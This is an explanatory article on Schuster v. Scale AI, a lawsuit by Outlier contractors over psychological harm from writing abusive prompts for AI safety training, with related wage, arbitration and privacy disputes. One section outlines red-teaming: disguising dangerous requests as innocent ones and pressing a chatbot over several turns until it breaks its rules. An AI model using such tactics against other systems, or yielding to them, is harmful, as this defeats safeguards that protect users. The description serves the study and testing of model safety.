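# Schuster v. Scale AI: the lawsuit over psychological harm to Outlier contractors

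## The work and the first lawsuit, to December 2024

*Schuster v. Scale AI* is a proposed class action over the psychological harm that freelancers say they suffered while writing and reviewing violent and abusive material to train AI models. In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of a larger group, and the case binds that group only if a judge certifies it. Six freelancers filed this suit on 17 January 2025 in the federal court in San Francisco against Scale AI, Outlier AI and Smart Ecosystem. They allege that the companies failed to disclose how disturbing the work was, ignored requests for support and retaliated against people who complained (Morgante, *AI Trainers Exposed to ‘Deeply Unsettling’ Content File Suit*, 2025).

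### Scale AI and Outlier

Scale AI sells training data, the examples from which machine-learning models learn. Alexandr Wang founded the San Francisco company in 2016, as a teenager. Its contractors began by labelling data, for instance marking up images to help Cruise's and Waymo's self-driving cars interpret their surroundings, according to an SFGate report discussed in Slashdot's *San Francisco Unicorn 'Scale AI' Accused of Wage Theft*. The company later moved into text for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. By 2024 investors valued it at about $13.8 billion, and its customers included OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, according to Nieman Lab's *Meet the journalists training AI models for Meta and OpenAI* (2025).

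Much of the text comes from Outlier, an online platform Scale opened in 2023, where freelancers write, rate and correct material that goes into AI models. Scale calls these freelancers "contributors", while the lawyers suing it call them "taskers". The third defendant is Smart Ecosystem, and a copyright notice for "Smart Ecosystems" appears at the bottom of Outlier web pages.

Recruiters seek out people who can write. One journalism graduate told Nieman Lab that Outlier messaged her through her university's job portal, and that she was soon working close to full-time at about $35 an hour. A freelance reporter in California found a listing on LinkedIn and earned $17 to $20 an hour on most projects. Rates elsewhere were lower. A British student interviewed for AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* started at $15 an hour. Over three months, he worked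 about 36 paid hours and spent 12 unpaid hours in training. At his starting rate, that averages about $11.25 an hour, counting the training.

In a later guide for newcomers, Outlier puts hourly pay at $10 to $50. The rate is set per task, so it can change within a project, and the work stops when the customer has all the data it needs. Outlier also advertises more than 900,000 "verified experts" in 52 countries and more than $600 million in payments, but doesn't date these figures. They average under $700 per person, so most of those people have presumably earned a small side income from the platform or none.

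Outlier's freelancers also sign non-disclosure agreements. Projects have code names such as "Cabbage Patch", and AlgorithmWatch found that most workers do not know which client they are working for and are not allowed to discuss the specifics of a job with outsiders. This limits whom they can talk to if a task upsets them.

### How a safety task works

Most of the work the journalists described to Nieman Lab was close to ordinary fact-checking. They checked whether a chatbot's cover letter matched the job advertisement, or whether a scholar would recognise its reading of Hamlet's soliloquy. The Californian reporter said her instructions were to flag chats that turned explicit, not to rate them. On safety projects, by contrast, workers write, label or rate explicit and other harmful material so that a model learns to recognise or refuse it.

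Models need such examples because they first learn from an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the internet, and some of that text is abusive. Developers have two main remedies, and both require people to handle the abusive material. One is to train a separate detector on labelled examples of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse, and use it to screen what the chatbot takes in and puts out. FlowingData's *Manual removal of harmful text to train AI models* (2023) quotes TIME magazine's description of OpenAI doing this. The other is to teach the chatbot itself how to answer, using examples of difficult requests with good and bad replies.

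On a project about self-harm, for example, the worker reads the guidelines, opens a task and writes a message like one a person in crisis might send to a chatbot. On some projects, the worker deliberately tries to get harmful output from the model, such as by disguising a dangerous request as an innocent one. This is called red-teaming, and its purpose is to find and fix the model's weaknesses.

The worker judges the model's answer against a set of rules. Outlier's *What AI safety evaluation looks like* sorts questions into three levels of risk. A benign question should get a full answer, and hedging counts as a mistake. A borderline question should get general information without dangerous specifics. An extreme question should get either a soft refusal, which steers the user towards something safe that the model can help with, or a hard refusal, which declines and explains why. So a worker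 on the self-harm project has to decide what kind of message they have just written, what kind of reply it deserved, and how far the model's reply fell short. They may then write the reply the model should have given, or continue the conversation to see whether the model breaks the rules on the fourth or fifth attempt.

How developers use the work depends on its form. Scale described the cycle on a slide in its presentation with the law firm DLA Piper (2024). Developers use rewritten answers for supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on demonstrations of the responses they want. They use ratings for reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the usual version, a second model learns to predict which answers people will prefer, and the developer adjusts the chatbot until its answers score well. Developers can also use the prompts to test the next version. Scale's customers buy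 the data from Scale and run the training themselves.

The slide describes red-teaming as "a driver of the data flywheel", which helps explain why this work continues after the first few thousand examples. Once a model reliably refuses the known prompts, training on them further does little, so somebody has to think of new ones. It is unclear how many of Outlier's freelancers do this. In *Scale’s role in building a safer internet*, Scale AI describes responding to harmful prompts as a "relatively small but important part" of what the freelancers contribute, but gives no number.

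Writing red-teaming prompts differs from content moderation, the better-known form of work with harmful content. A moderator looks at a picture or video that somebody else has made, decides whether it breaks the rules, and moves on to the next. A prompt writer has to invent a scenario, describe it convincingly and stay with it while the model replies. The *Schuster* plaintiffs say some of these exchanges lasted for hours and took complete concentration because the AI kept asking follow-up questions about the scene, according to Workforce Bulletin's *Training Artificial Intelligence and Employer Liability*. On the other hand, the writer works with text rather than images and has some control over what goes on the page. Composing such material plausibly affects people differently from seeing it, but the description of the task doesn't establish that it affects them more severely.

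### The moderators, the Kenyan labellers and Clarkson

Facebook had already settled with moderators over psychological harm from this kind of work. In May 2020 it agreed to pay $52 million to current and former contract workers who had developed post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) after viewing and removing graphic posts. More than 10,000 moderators at sites in four states could each receive $1,000, according to WGBH's *In settlement, Facebook to pay $52 million to content moderators with PTSD* (2020). Those with a diagnosis connected to the job could also have their treatment covered and claim up to $50,000 in further damages.

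The larger figures were maximums. Some moderators could get up to $6,000 towards treatment, but individual payouts were likely to shrink if most of the class qualified (IPS News, *Facebook will pay $52 million in settlement with moderators who developed PTSD*, 2020). Split evenly among 10,000 people, $52 million is $5,200 each, before any lawyers' fees. The parties filed the preliminary agreement in San Mateo Superior Court (Axios, *Facebook to pay $52 million to settle with moderators that got PTSD*, 2020). It left no ruling on what a technology company owes the people who look at such material for it.

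Facebook also promised changes to the work. Its software would mute audio by default and show video in black and white, for 80 percent of moderators by the end of 2020 and for the rest in 2021. Moderators would get monthly group therapy, according to Engadget's *Facebook will pay content moderators $52 million in PTSD settlement*. They would also get weekly one-to-one sessions with a licensed professional, and a counsellor would be available within 24 hours in a crisis, according to The Week's *Facebook reaches 'landmark' settlement with moderators who may have developed PTSD*. Mlot, a reporter at PCMag, added that the terms required screening for emotional resilience during hiring.

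Not much of this carries over to Outlier. Muting doesn't help freelancers with text they are writing themselves, and they work from home, so they can't have the on-site counselling that Facebook's moderators had. The therapy sessions could transfer, since they can be held by video, and so could the screening.

The link between chatbots and this sort of harm became public in January 2023, when TIME reported on Kenyan workers who had labelled abusive text for OpenAI through an outsourcing company called Sama. They were paid about $2 an hour, according to the headline of Boing Boing's *ChatGPT pays Kenyan workers $2 an hour to review obscene content* (2023). One labeller told TIME that he had recurring visions after reading a particular passage, and called the experience "torture". An OpenAI spokesperson defended the purpose of the work in a statement quoted in Ali's *Graphic Content And Exploitive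 Wages* (2023), calling the classifying and filtering of harmful material "a necessary step" in keeping violent and sexual content out of training data and building tools that detect it. Sama ended the partnership because of the nature of the material. Such testimony cannot establish how many labellers were harmed, but this man was haunted by text that he read and labelled for his job. Contractors on Outlier's safety projects also write such text.

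Clarkson Law Firm, which brought the suits against Scale, had earlier sued OpenAI over its use of personal data. The firm, based in Malibu, California, calls itself a public-interest practice and has represented plaintiffs against technology companies over privacy and copyright. In June 2023 it sued OpenAI for collecting personal information from the web, but the plaintiffs dropped that case while keeping the right to refile, according to TechYes' *Class action lawsuit openai privacy dropped*. On 24 May 2024 Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed a Clarkson suit that accused OpenAI and Microsoft of training ChatGPT on stolen personal data. His two-page ruling said the 204-page complaint contained "swaths of unnecessary and distracting allegations" that made the legal claims nearly impossible to assess, as Brittain (2024) reported for Reuters. He also considered its policy concerns better suited to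 a town hall than a courtroom, according to Mealey's *Judge Faults Lengthy ChatGPT Complaint As Akin To Town Hall Fodder* (2024).

Chhabria did not rule on the merits and allowed the plaintiffs to file again. Ryan Clarkson, the firm's managing partner, promised to do so with "precision and brevity". The episode has some bearing on *Schuster* because his firm filed that case in the same federal district, and it too relies in part on California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which lets courts order restitution and stop unlawful or unfair business practices.

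### McKinney's wage suit

Clarkson's first case against Scale was about wages. On 10 December 2024, Steve McKinney, who had worked through Outlier until that June, sued in San Francisco Superior Court, a state court. The defendants were Scale, the staffing firm HireArt, and several Scale executives, including Wang. McKinney hoped to represent other Californian freelancers, perhaps 10,000 to 20,000 people according to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025).

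McKinney's central claim was that Scale misclassified its taskers as independent contractors when California law made them employees, with a right to the minimum wage, overtime and paid breaks. The state applies the ABC test, which presumes that a worker is an employee. To rebut the presumption, a company has to prove that the worker is free of its control, that the work falls outside its usual business, and that the worker customarily runs an independent business of the same kind. The second condition looks hard for Scale to prove, because its business is training data and the taskers produce it. *Scale AI sued by former worker alleging unlawful business practices* (Gold, 2024) quotes Lou Pechman, a New York employment lawyer, as saying that the facts in the complaint would make McKinney an employee "under any standard". His opinion assumes that McKinney described the facts accurately.

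McKinney said that Scale promised him $25 an hour but paid him only part of it. An algorithm handed out the tasks, each with a time limit, and pay dropped, sometimes to nothing, when a task ran over. He said taskers weren't paid for reading guidelines, asking for clarification or attending mandatory webinars, and that Scale moved them between projects that paid different rates. He also alleged that Scale made contractors install a tool that tracked much of their computer use and took periodic screenshots. His lawyers called this control "Orwellian". Glenn Danas, a partner at Clarkson Law Firm, went further in the firm's *Scale AI Misclassifies Workers*, describing software that logs "every keystroke".

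Some evidence from outside the case supports the claims about pay. AlgorithmWatch's reporters conducted more than 50 in-depth interviews with contractors for Outlier and its competitors. Outlier workers in several countries described unpaid training, an on-screen timer and lower rates once the allotted time ran out. A teacher in the United States described spending two hours reworking a document and facing no pay for it when the time ran out. Scale later settled McKinney's case for $12.5 million while denying liability, according to *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, a blog post by the law firm King & Siegel.

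As part of the case about working conditions, McKinney also alleged that many prompts dealt with suicidal thoughts, violence and other disturbing subjects, that Scale restricted breaks and outside research while people worked on them, and that workers who complained could lose their place on the platform. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Trainers Get Little Time to Create Safety Data, Suit Says* (2024), he alleged too that Scale gave workers too little time to develop safeguards, which included drafting possible responses to questions about self-harm and violence. If so, the time limits were a safety problem for the models' eventual users as well as a pay problem for the workers. Danas said the "gruesome content" had "greatly traumatized" many workers. Yet the relief that Clarkson listed when it announced the suit was mostly typical of a wage case: unpaid wages, overtime, statutory penalties,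 and an order to stop the practices. The list included no specific request for psychological treatment.

Scale's head of communications, Tom Channick, declined to discuss the litigation with Gold but said that contributors on sensitive projects get advance notice of the material, can opt out at any time and have access to health and wellness programs. Opting out could reduce a contributor's pay, however. Under the pay system that Outlier workers described to AlgorithmWatch, a person who abandons a task stops earning.

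## The complaint of January 2025 and Scale AI's response

Clarkson brought the psychological claims as a separate case just over five weeks after McKinney sued over wages. McKinney is reportedly one of the six plaintiffs, which would mean he sued Scale in state court over his pay and in federal court over his mental health. The federal case still relies on California law, since its two claims are negligence and violation of the UCL. A federal court can hear a large class action under state law if at least one class member comes from a different state than one of the defendants, and Outlier recruits well beyond California.

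All three defendants are Bay Area companies. The plaintiffs say their assignments were for corporate clients, including Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, as Morgante reported, but they sued none of the clients. Scale and its affiliates therefore have to answer for the work even if a client chose the topics. Meta and Microsoft later declined to comment when the news agency AFP asked about their relationships with Scale, according to CTV News' *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*. OpenAI told AFP that it has strict workplace safety rules for its subcontractors. Similar rules in Scale's contracts with its customers, if they exist, would be useful evidence of which precautions the industry thought reasonable.

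### What the plaintiffs allege

The plaintiffs say the companies didn't accurately disclose how disturbing the work would be. This could be true even if the contractors received a vague or understated warning. A second law firm, Migliaccio & Rathod, makes the stronger claim that taskers had no warning about the nature of the work before they accepted assignments. Its page, *Traumatic AI Content Investigation*, names the same three companies, but the firm wrote it to find clients and may have drawn on the *Schuster* complaint, so it adds little independent support.

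The subjects included suicidal thoughts, predation, child sexual assault and other violence, according to a summary by Epstein Becker Green, a law firm that advises employers. In court documents seen by AFP from several cases against Scale, workers said they had to talk to a chatbot about how to kill oneself, poison someone or commit murder.

The plaintiffs' case depends more on the conversations that followed the first message, which they say lasted for hours, than on any one such question, which a detective novelist might well type in a few seconds. Gazetteer SF's *Scale AI gets hit with another labor lawsuit* quotes a passage that describes workers having to "immerse themselves in deeply unsettling, often traumatic scenarios".

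Conversations of that length are a little hard to reconcile with the time limits McKinney described in his wage suit. The limits on conversation projects may have been generous, workers may have continued without pay, or one scenario may have stretched over several tasks. The platform's timestamps should show which, as well as how many hours each plaintiff spent on violent material and how many on other topics, such as cover letters and Hamlet.

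The plaintiffs say the companies ignored workers who asked for support and retaliated against those who complained. According to Migliaccio & Rathod, the retaliation included sudden removal from projects, and McKinney had made a similar allegation in the wage case. A company can punish a freelancer without dismissing them by no longer sending them work. Taskers also had no way to appeal against the automated system that controlled their work and income, according to Clarkson Law Firm's *AI Taskers and Trainers*.

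The plaintiffs say that repeated exposure to this material gave them PTSD, depression, anxiety and other problems with mental functioning. Epstein Becker Green lists these injuries for the group and does not say which plaintiff has which diagnosis. If the case reaches trial, each plaintiff would have to prove their own injury.

### Negligence

To win on negligence, a plaintiff has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused them damage.

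California law starts from a general duty to take ordinary care not to injure others. The plaintiffs' alleged facts fit that duty fairly well. On their account, the companies recruited them, assigned the topics and knew what a project involved before the worker did. The risk was also foreseeable. Facebook had settled with its moderators in 2020, and TIME had published the Kenyan labellers' accounts in January 2023, the year Outlier opened. Scale could reply that moderators mostly dealt with real images and videos, but the Kenyan labellers were reading text.

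The alleged breaches are the inaccurate disclosure, the lack of adequate support and safeguards, and the failure to act on requests for help. A court would have to decide what a reasonable company would have done. One possible standard comes from the law firm Epstein Becker Green, which advised employers after the suit began to tell workers what kind of data to expect, let them opt out, train them to deal with traumatic content, provide mental health care, and have a procedure for investigating complaints. This advice is cautious, and a court could set the standard lower. But the measures don't look expensive for a company of Scale's size, and Scale says it already takes many of them.

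To prove causation, the plaintiffs must connect their illnesses both to the work and to what the companies failed to do. The first link requires them to address other possible causes, such as earlier trauma or money trouble. The second is simpler for a tasker who would have declined the project after a full warning than for one who would have taken it anyway because they needed the money. The poor warning didn't cause the latter's injury, so they would have to argue that counselling or a quick transfer to other work would have prevented it or made it milder.

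The damage consists of the illnesses. Damages for negligence can cover treatment, lost earnings and suffering. They can sometimes also include medical monitoring, in which the defendant pays to screen people who may fall ill later. Monitoring would suit a class like this one, in which many people had similar exposure and only some have symptoms. Epstein Becker Green include it among the resources employers should consider offering before a court orders them to.

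### What the Unfair Competition Law adds

The UCL claim challenges the companies' business practices. The statute covers practices that are unlawful under another law, such as a workplace safety rule, as well as those that are unfair or likely to deceive. The allegation about recruitment fits the last category. If Outlier attracted people with a misleading description of the work, that description could violate the UCL whether or not a particular reader later became ill.

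The UCL's remedies also differ from those for negligence. An order to change the companies' practices would help people who join the platform in future. Restitution only returns money or property that a defendant wrongly obtained. It doesn't compensate for PTSD, so the UCL can't replace the negligence claim for someone who needs years of therapy. A private plaintiff must also have lost money or property to sue under the statute, which is an awkward requirement in a case about psychological harm. The obvious loss to claim here is unpaid time.

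The UCL also gives workers more time to sue. They have up to four years to bring a claim for unfair business practices, as Clarkson Law Firm notes, compared with two years for an ordinary personal injury claim in California. The extra time makes little difference to the named plaintiffs' claims about their Outlier work in *Schuster*, because the platform was at most about two years old when they sued.

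### Moral injury and institutional betrayal

The plaintiffs also use two ideas from psychology. Moral injury means the emotional, behavioural and relational problems that can follow from acting against deeply held values. The psychiatrist Jonathan Shay developed the idea in the 1990s from his work with Vietnam veterans. Institutional betrayal, a term from the psychologist Jennifer Freyd, is the further harm an organisation does to people who depend on it when it fails to prevent their injury or respond to it properly.

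The law firm Epstein Becker Green advises employers to treat both ideas as legal claims that workers may assert, but the only causes of action in *Schuster* are negligence and violation of the UCL. Both ideas describe kinds of harm and help explain how the alleged conduct caused that harm, but neither is a psychiatric diagnosis.

Moral injury fits prompt writers better than most moderators, because a prompt writer on a red-teaming project may have to write an abuser's side of a conversation. If doing so violates the writer's values, the injury comes partly from having written the words, so the fact that they were only text is no defence. Facebook's moderators could not make this argument as easily as the plaintiffs can.

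In fairness, the tasker writes the abuser's lines so that a chatbot will refuse to help real abusers, and many people would consider that decent. A soldier who believes in the war can still come home with a moral injury, but a good purpose probably helps, at least when the person can see that the work serves it. Outlier's secrecy makes that harder to see, because a tasker who doesn't know the client's name has little chance of finding out whether the model became any safer.

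A real choice to opt out could strengthen Scale's legal position but worsen the moral injury, because people tend to feel guiltier about what they chose to do than about what they had to do. The plaintiffs avoid this problem by saying that the work was required.

The idea of institutional betrayal focuses on the companies' response rather than the material. The companies could answer a request for help even if building a safe chatbot requires people to write such prompts. The idea may also suit a class action, because six people will have different medical histories, but a policy of ignoring support requests, if there was one, would have affected everyone who asked for support.

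### Scale AI's answers

Scale answered the suit partly by attacking Clarkson, pointing to the earlier dismissal of one of the firm's complaints. That dismissal was in a different case and didn't reach the merits, so it has no bearing on what happened to the taskers. In May 2025, after another wage suit, the Scale spokesperson Natalia Montalvo told Gazetteer SF that feedback from contributors was "overwhelmingly positive" and that the company would fight "inaccurate claims related to the contributor experience". The feedback may well be positive, but most of the satisfied contributors may never have had a project like those in the complaint, since Scale itself describes responding to harmful prompts as a small part of what contributors do.

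Danas, the Clarkson partner, made a much broader argument. He told TechCrunch, in a comment that Clarkson Law Firm reproduces, that unless the law holds big technology companies accountable, "workers will continue to be exploited to train this unregulated technology for profit". That is a political argument that no document from Scale could prove or disprove. The disagreements about warnings, opting out, support and retaliation are mostly factual, and the platform's records could do much to settle them.

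Scale AI says it gives contributors advance notice about their tasks, including when the content may involve violence or abuse. The plaintiffs say the disclosure was inaccurate. Both could be true, since a contractor told only that "This project may contain sensitive content" has been given notice but wouldn't know to expect an afternoon of conversation about child abuse. The best evidence would be the onboarding screens each plaintiff saw for each project, and a record of when they saw them. The timing matters because a warning is less useful to someone who has already done hours of unpaid training.

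A later account suggests that notices on Outlier can be wrong. In The Guardian's *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps* (2026), a student said that workers on one project had been promised no nudity or gore, but that a transcript of pornographic audio then appeared among the tasks. An unnamed source told the newspaper that Scale shuts down tasks when somebody flags inappropriate content. This rule is sensible, but it takes effect only after at least one worker has come across the material. It also has little relevance to red-teaming, where workers are deliberately assigned disturbing subjects.

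The same source said Scale takes on no projects involving pornography or child sexual abuse material. This may not contradict the plaintiffs, who list child sexual assault among their subjects. "Child sexual abuse material" usually means images and videos, and the federal definition of child pornography covers visual depictions. A company could refuse all such images and still have freelancers write text conversations about abuse, so that a chatbot learns to shut them down. The project instructions and saved chats would show whether Scale did this.

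The dispute over opting out is harder to settle. Scale AI describes participation as "always optional" and says that leaving a project doesn't affect anyone's ability to keep working on the platform. It also told AFP that workers can stop a task at any time. The plaintiffs say they were required to do the work. A "skip" button would literally disprove this, but a freelancer also needs to know whether there will be other work after pressing it. Matching opt-out logs with payment records could answer that. If people who left sensitive projects typically waited weeks for their next paid task, while similar workers who stayed waited a day or two, leaving cost them income even though their accounts remained open. The number of opt-outs alone would prove little, since a low figure could mean that few people minded the work or that few could afford to leave it.

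Scale lists weekly wellness sessions and dedicated programmes for people who need help with difficult material, and it told AFP about an anonymous hotline. Gazetteer SF reports that the complaint alleges there was no mental health support at all, while Epstein Becker Green reports a milder allegation, that the support was insufficient. Scale could defeat the stronger claim with dated invitations showing that the plaintiffs had access to these services while they were working. The milder claim would survive that evidence and would probably depend on expert testimony about what a weekly session can do for somebody with PTSD. The hotline's records may be less useful, because an anonymous service shouldn't be able to show who called.

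Scale's statement on its safeguards includes a testimonial from Scott O'Neil, a contributor Scale selected, who says that workers can skip any uncomfortable task with "no questions asked". His testimonial is evidence that workers can skip tasks, but he also says he has never felt the need to use the wellness resources, so it is not evidence of their quality.

Scale's published assurances are weakest on retaliation. Its promise of continued access covers people who leave a project but doesn't mention people who complain about one. Support requests are dated, and removals from projects presumably are too, so it should be possible to check whether removals tended to follow requests. Timing alone wouldn't be enough to show retaliation, because projects end and Outlier drops people for poor work. A better test would compare workers who complained with workers on the same project who had similar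 quality scores but didn't complain. If Scale monitored its contractors as closely as McKinney alleges, it may have unusually good evidence of whether it retaliated.

The evidence of the plaintiffs' injuries is mainly in their own medical records, but Scale holds most of the other evidence. The plaintiffs can demand that evidence if the case reaches discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side has to hand over relevant evidence.

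## The legal obstacles and the course of the suits, 2025 to 2026

*Schuster* may never have reached discovery. By early December 2026 there were no public reports of a ruling on the claims, an order sending the plaintiffs to arbitration, or a settlement. The most recent reports that the case was pending are from about October 2025, and Epstein Becker Green's *Tasked with Troubling Content* describes the federal court in San Francisco as "currently confronted with" the dispute. The lack of news since then is weak evidence of the case's status, because plaintiffs can drop a suit, or a judge can send it to private arbitration, without press coverage.

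### Employees or contractors

The plaintiffs' main legal difficulty is that their own lawyers, Clarkson, argued in a wage suit that taskers are employees. In California, an employee who is hurt at work normally claims workers' compensation, insurance that pays for treatment and part of the lost wages whether or not the employer was at fault. In return, section 3602 of the state's Labor Code usually makes compensation the employee's only remedy against the employer, and it pays nothing for pain and suffering. So if taskers are employees, the negligence claim in *Schuster* could fail.

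Clarkson Law Firm can't easily avoid this by using a different definition of "employee" in each case, because the ABC test it relies on for wages also applies to workers' compensation. Some freelance writers and editors are exempt from the test, but only if they can set or negotiate their own rates and meet other conditions, and Outlier sets the rates. However, federal procedure lets plaintiffs plead inconsistent theories, so the lawyers can argue that the taskers were contractors whom Scale injured through negligence or, failing that, employees whom Scale left uninsured.

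To use the workers' compensation defence, Scale would have to argue that the taskers were employees, after years of calling them independent contractors. Winning that argument could help other taskers claim unpaid wages and overtime. King & Siegel, a firm that represents employees, thinks the risk of such a finding across thousands of workers was large enough to justify Scale's settlement of the wage case. Scale might well prefer to fight *Schuster* on other grounds first.

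Even if a court found that the taskers were employees, they could still sue if Scale had not carried workers' compensation insurance for them. Section 3706 of the Labor Code lets employees sue an uninsured employer for damages as if the compensation system did not apply. Under section 3708, the court then presumes that the employer's negligence caused the injury unless the employer proves otherwise. The employer can't argue in its defense that the employee was careless or accepted the risk. The *Schuster* plaintiffs would therefore be in a better position than an ordinary contractor who sues for negligence.

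A company that regards its workers as contractors has no obvious reason to buy this insurance for them, so the exception may well apply. But Scale also has ordinary employees, and a policy covering all employees could include any workers Scale misclassified as contractors. The insurer might object to covering thousands of people without having collected premiums for them. The plaintiffs would need to see the policies for the months in which they worked.

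California workers' compensation covers a psychiatric injury only if work was the predominant cause, and generally only if the person worked for the employer for at least six months. The six-month requirement does not apply to injuries caused by sudden and extraordinary events, but a series of assigned tasks does not seem sudden. A tasker who was an insured employee and developed PTSD after three months might therefore get no compensation and still be unable to sue.

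An employer can also lose some of its protection by fraudulently concealing an injury and its connection to the work, if the injury gets worse as a result. To use this exception, the plaintiffs would have to show that the companies hid an illness the plaintiffs already had, but their main complaint is that the companies hid how disturbing the work would be.

If the taskers really were contractors, workers' compensation doesn't apply and they can sue for negligence, but Scale then has a different defence. Under the *Privette* doctrine, named after a 1993 California Supreme Court decision, a person who hires an independent contractor is presumed to hand over responsibility for safety on the job as well. The hirer usually isn't liable if the contractor's employees get hurt, and the court later extended the rule to injured contractors themselves. Most of the cases involve construction or work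 on somebody's property, such as roofing and window cleaning. A judge might decide that the doctrine makes little sense for a person typing at home into Outlier's own software.

Even if the doctrine applies, a hirer can be liable for failing to warn of a danger that it knew about and the contractor couldn't reasonably have discovered. It can also be liable if it kept control over the work and used that control in a way that contributed to the injury. The control argument is risky for the plaintiffs, because evidence that Scale controlled the work is also evidence that they were employees. The failure-to-warn argument doesn't carry that risk, which makes the onboarding screens more important.

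The UCL claim depends less on the taskers' status, but it is difficult to bring in federal court. Under *Sonner v. Premier Nutrition*, a 2020 appeals ruling, a plaintiff seeking restitution in federal court must show that ordinary damages would be inadequate, and the negligence claim in *Schuster* seeks damages. A plaintiff who wants a federal court to order changes to Outlier's practices normally has to show that those practices are likely to harm them again. McKinney would have trouble showing this because he stopped working through Outlier in June 2024.

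### Arbitration

All of this assumes that a judge decides the case. Many companies' contracts require people to bring disputes individually before a private arbitrator, and federal law generally makes courts enforce these clauses. Scale's general terms of service waive class actions and let users opt out of arbitration, according to *Class Action Waiver* on ConductAtlas, a site that summarises companies' terms, but freelancers on Outlier may have accepted different terms. The contract that counts in *Schuster* is the one each plaintiff accepted on joining, along with any later version they agreed to.

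The six plaintiffs may be in different positions, since one who opted out of the arbitration clause in time could stay in court while another with the same complaint had to leave. California courts also refuse to enforce a clause that is unconscionable, which means that the company imposed it unfairly and its terms are one-sided. A freelancer who had to click through a standard contract before starting work has a decent argument that the clause was imposed unfairly. Whether its terms are one-sided depends on details such as who pays the arbitrator and whether Scale has to arbitrate its own claims too.

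California also doesn't let a contract take away a person's right to seek, in any forum, a UCL order that protects the general public. This rule probably helps the plaintiffs only a little, because an order about warnings and counselling on Outlier would mainly protect its contributors.

Arbitration wouldn't end the negligence claims. A person with severe PTSD may have a claim large enough to pursue alone, which is rarely true of someone owed $200 in wages. People with milder symptoms would lose more, since few lawyers would take their cases one at a time. Arbitration is also usually private, so the evidence about warnings and retaliation might never become public.

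Arbitration didn't stop McKinney's wage suit. The claims were moving towards trial when the parties settled through mediation before a retired judge, according to King & Siegel. Scale may have had no arbitration clause it could use against him, or it may have chosen not to rely on one. It could still seek arbitration in the federal case.

### The TikTok moderators' case

The closest parallel to have gone through the courts is a suit by two content moderators, Young and Velez, against TikTok's parent company, ByteDance. It was also a proposed class action over psychological harm in the federal court in San Francisco. The moderators had to view disturbing videos for their jobs, including child pornography, and claimed TikTok's software may have made the harm worse, according to Courthouse News' *TikTok wins bid to force arbitration in class action over workplace harms*.

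Judge Chhabria sent Velez's claims to arbitration in October 2023, seven months before he dismissed Clarkson's complaint against OpenAI and Microsoft. The order required arbitration with the outside contractor Velez had worked for, but TikTok had requested the order and benefited from it. Courts sometimes let a company use an arbitration clause in a contract it never signed, typically when the claims are closely tied to that contract.

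Scale might not need that extra step. Outlier's taskers deal with the platform directly, so if their contract with one of the three defendants has a valid arbitration clause, that defendant can invoke it as a party. The other two might have to argue that the clause also protects them, although they aren't parties to the contract. In this respect, the taskers are probably more exposed to arbitration than TikTok's moderators were.

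The *Schuster* plaintiffs are better placed on the duty of care than TikTok moderators who work for a contractor, because they sued the companies that, on their account, gave them the work directly. The moderators have to explain why TikTok, and not only their employer, was responsible for their safety.

The TikTok case continued after the order against Velez, but the court refused to certify a class in February 2025, a few weeks after the *Schuster* plaintiffs sued. The case settled that August. Without a certified class, a settlement normally binds only the people who brought the suit, so other moderators would have had to bring their own claims.

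Certification may be just as difficult in *Schuster*. In a federal class action for damages, the questions class members share must outweigh those that differ from person to person. The taskers share some important questions, such as whether Outlier's standard warnings were accurate. But one tasker may have spent 200 hours writing about child abuse while another spent an afternoon on insults. If the class includes people outside California, the judge may also have to apply the negligence law of several states.

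The plaintiffs could ask the judge to certify a class for only one issue, such as whether the warnings were adequate, and leave each person's injury for a separate trial. This would suit the facts of *Schuster* fairly well, but would still leave a great many trials. Facebook's moderators avoided the problem by settling as a class. The judge in a class settlement has to decide whether the deal is fair, but not how to try the claims of 10,000 people.

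### The wage settlement

The wage litigation got further. The parties to McKinney's suit agreed to settle in 2025, and the San Francisco Superior Court later gave preliminary approval to a $12.5 million fund. The class consists of everyone who worked as a contributor for Scale or Smart Ecosystem, or through HireArt, while living in California between 10 December 2020 and 28 February 2026. The period starts exactly four years before McKinney sued, matching the UCL's time limit.

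If the class has 10,000 to 20,000 members, as estimated in reports when the suit was new, the fund averages $625 to $1,250 per member before lawyers' fees and other costs. The average could be lower, since the class now includes people who joined more than a year after McKinney filed. The settlement is small for Scale, at less than 0.05 percent of the company's valuation of more than $29 billion when Meta invested roughly $14 billion in June 2025.

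Preliminary approval means the judge considers the deal reasonable enough to put to the class. Members can then object or opt out before the judge decides whether to grant final approval. There is no public report of final approval.

The settlement's release, in which class members give up certain claims in exchange for payment, could matter more to the *Schuster* plaintiffs than the money. A Californian contributor with PTSD could belong to both classes. A release limited to wages and penalties wouldn't affect the negligence claim, but one covering every claim arising from the facts in McKinney's complaint might bar it, because he also complained about the disturbing prompts. Lawyers in wage cases often exclude personal injuries from the release, and in California a private settlement can't dispose of a workers' compensation claim without approval from the compensation authorities. The exact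 wording still matters to a contributor with a serious injury, who must decide whether to opt out before the deadline.

The settlement doesn't decide whether taskers are employees, since Scale denied liability and no court ruled on the question. But once Californian contributors have released their wage claims up to February 2026, Scale may risk less by arguing in *Schuster* that they were employees whose injuries belong in the workers' compensation system. It would still have to consider possible wage claims from later contributors and people in other states.

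Some of those people have brought their own suits. Chloe Agape, who is based in New York City according to Gazetteer SF, sued Scale and HireArt in San Francisco Superior Court on 9 May 2025, alleging wage theft and other violations of labour law. The Californian settlement wouldn't cover any work she did while living in New York.

### Official inquiries and privacy complaints

On the day Agape sued, the US Department of Labor dropped an investigation of Scale that had begun under President Biden. Babu (2025) reported the decision for Reuters in *US Department of Labor closes investigation into Scale AI*. The closure isn't a finding that Scale obeyed the law, and it doesn't prevent workers from suing under state law. The city of San Francisco has also looked into Scale's treatment of its workers, with no reported outcome.

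The newest complaints are about privacy. On 27 October 2026 noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, filed five complaints against Scale on behalf of individual Outlier workers: two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. It accuses Scale of tracking people with advertising and analytics tools while they work, requiring repeated biometric identity checks, and not answering their requests for their own data (Rijo, 2026, *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*). The group went to four regulators because Scale has no main establishment in the European Union, so no single national authority takes the lead.

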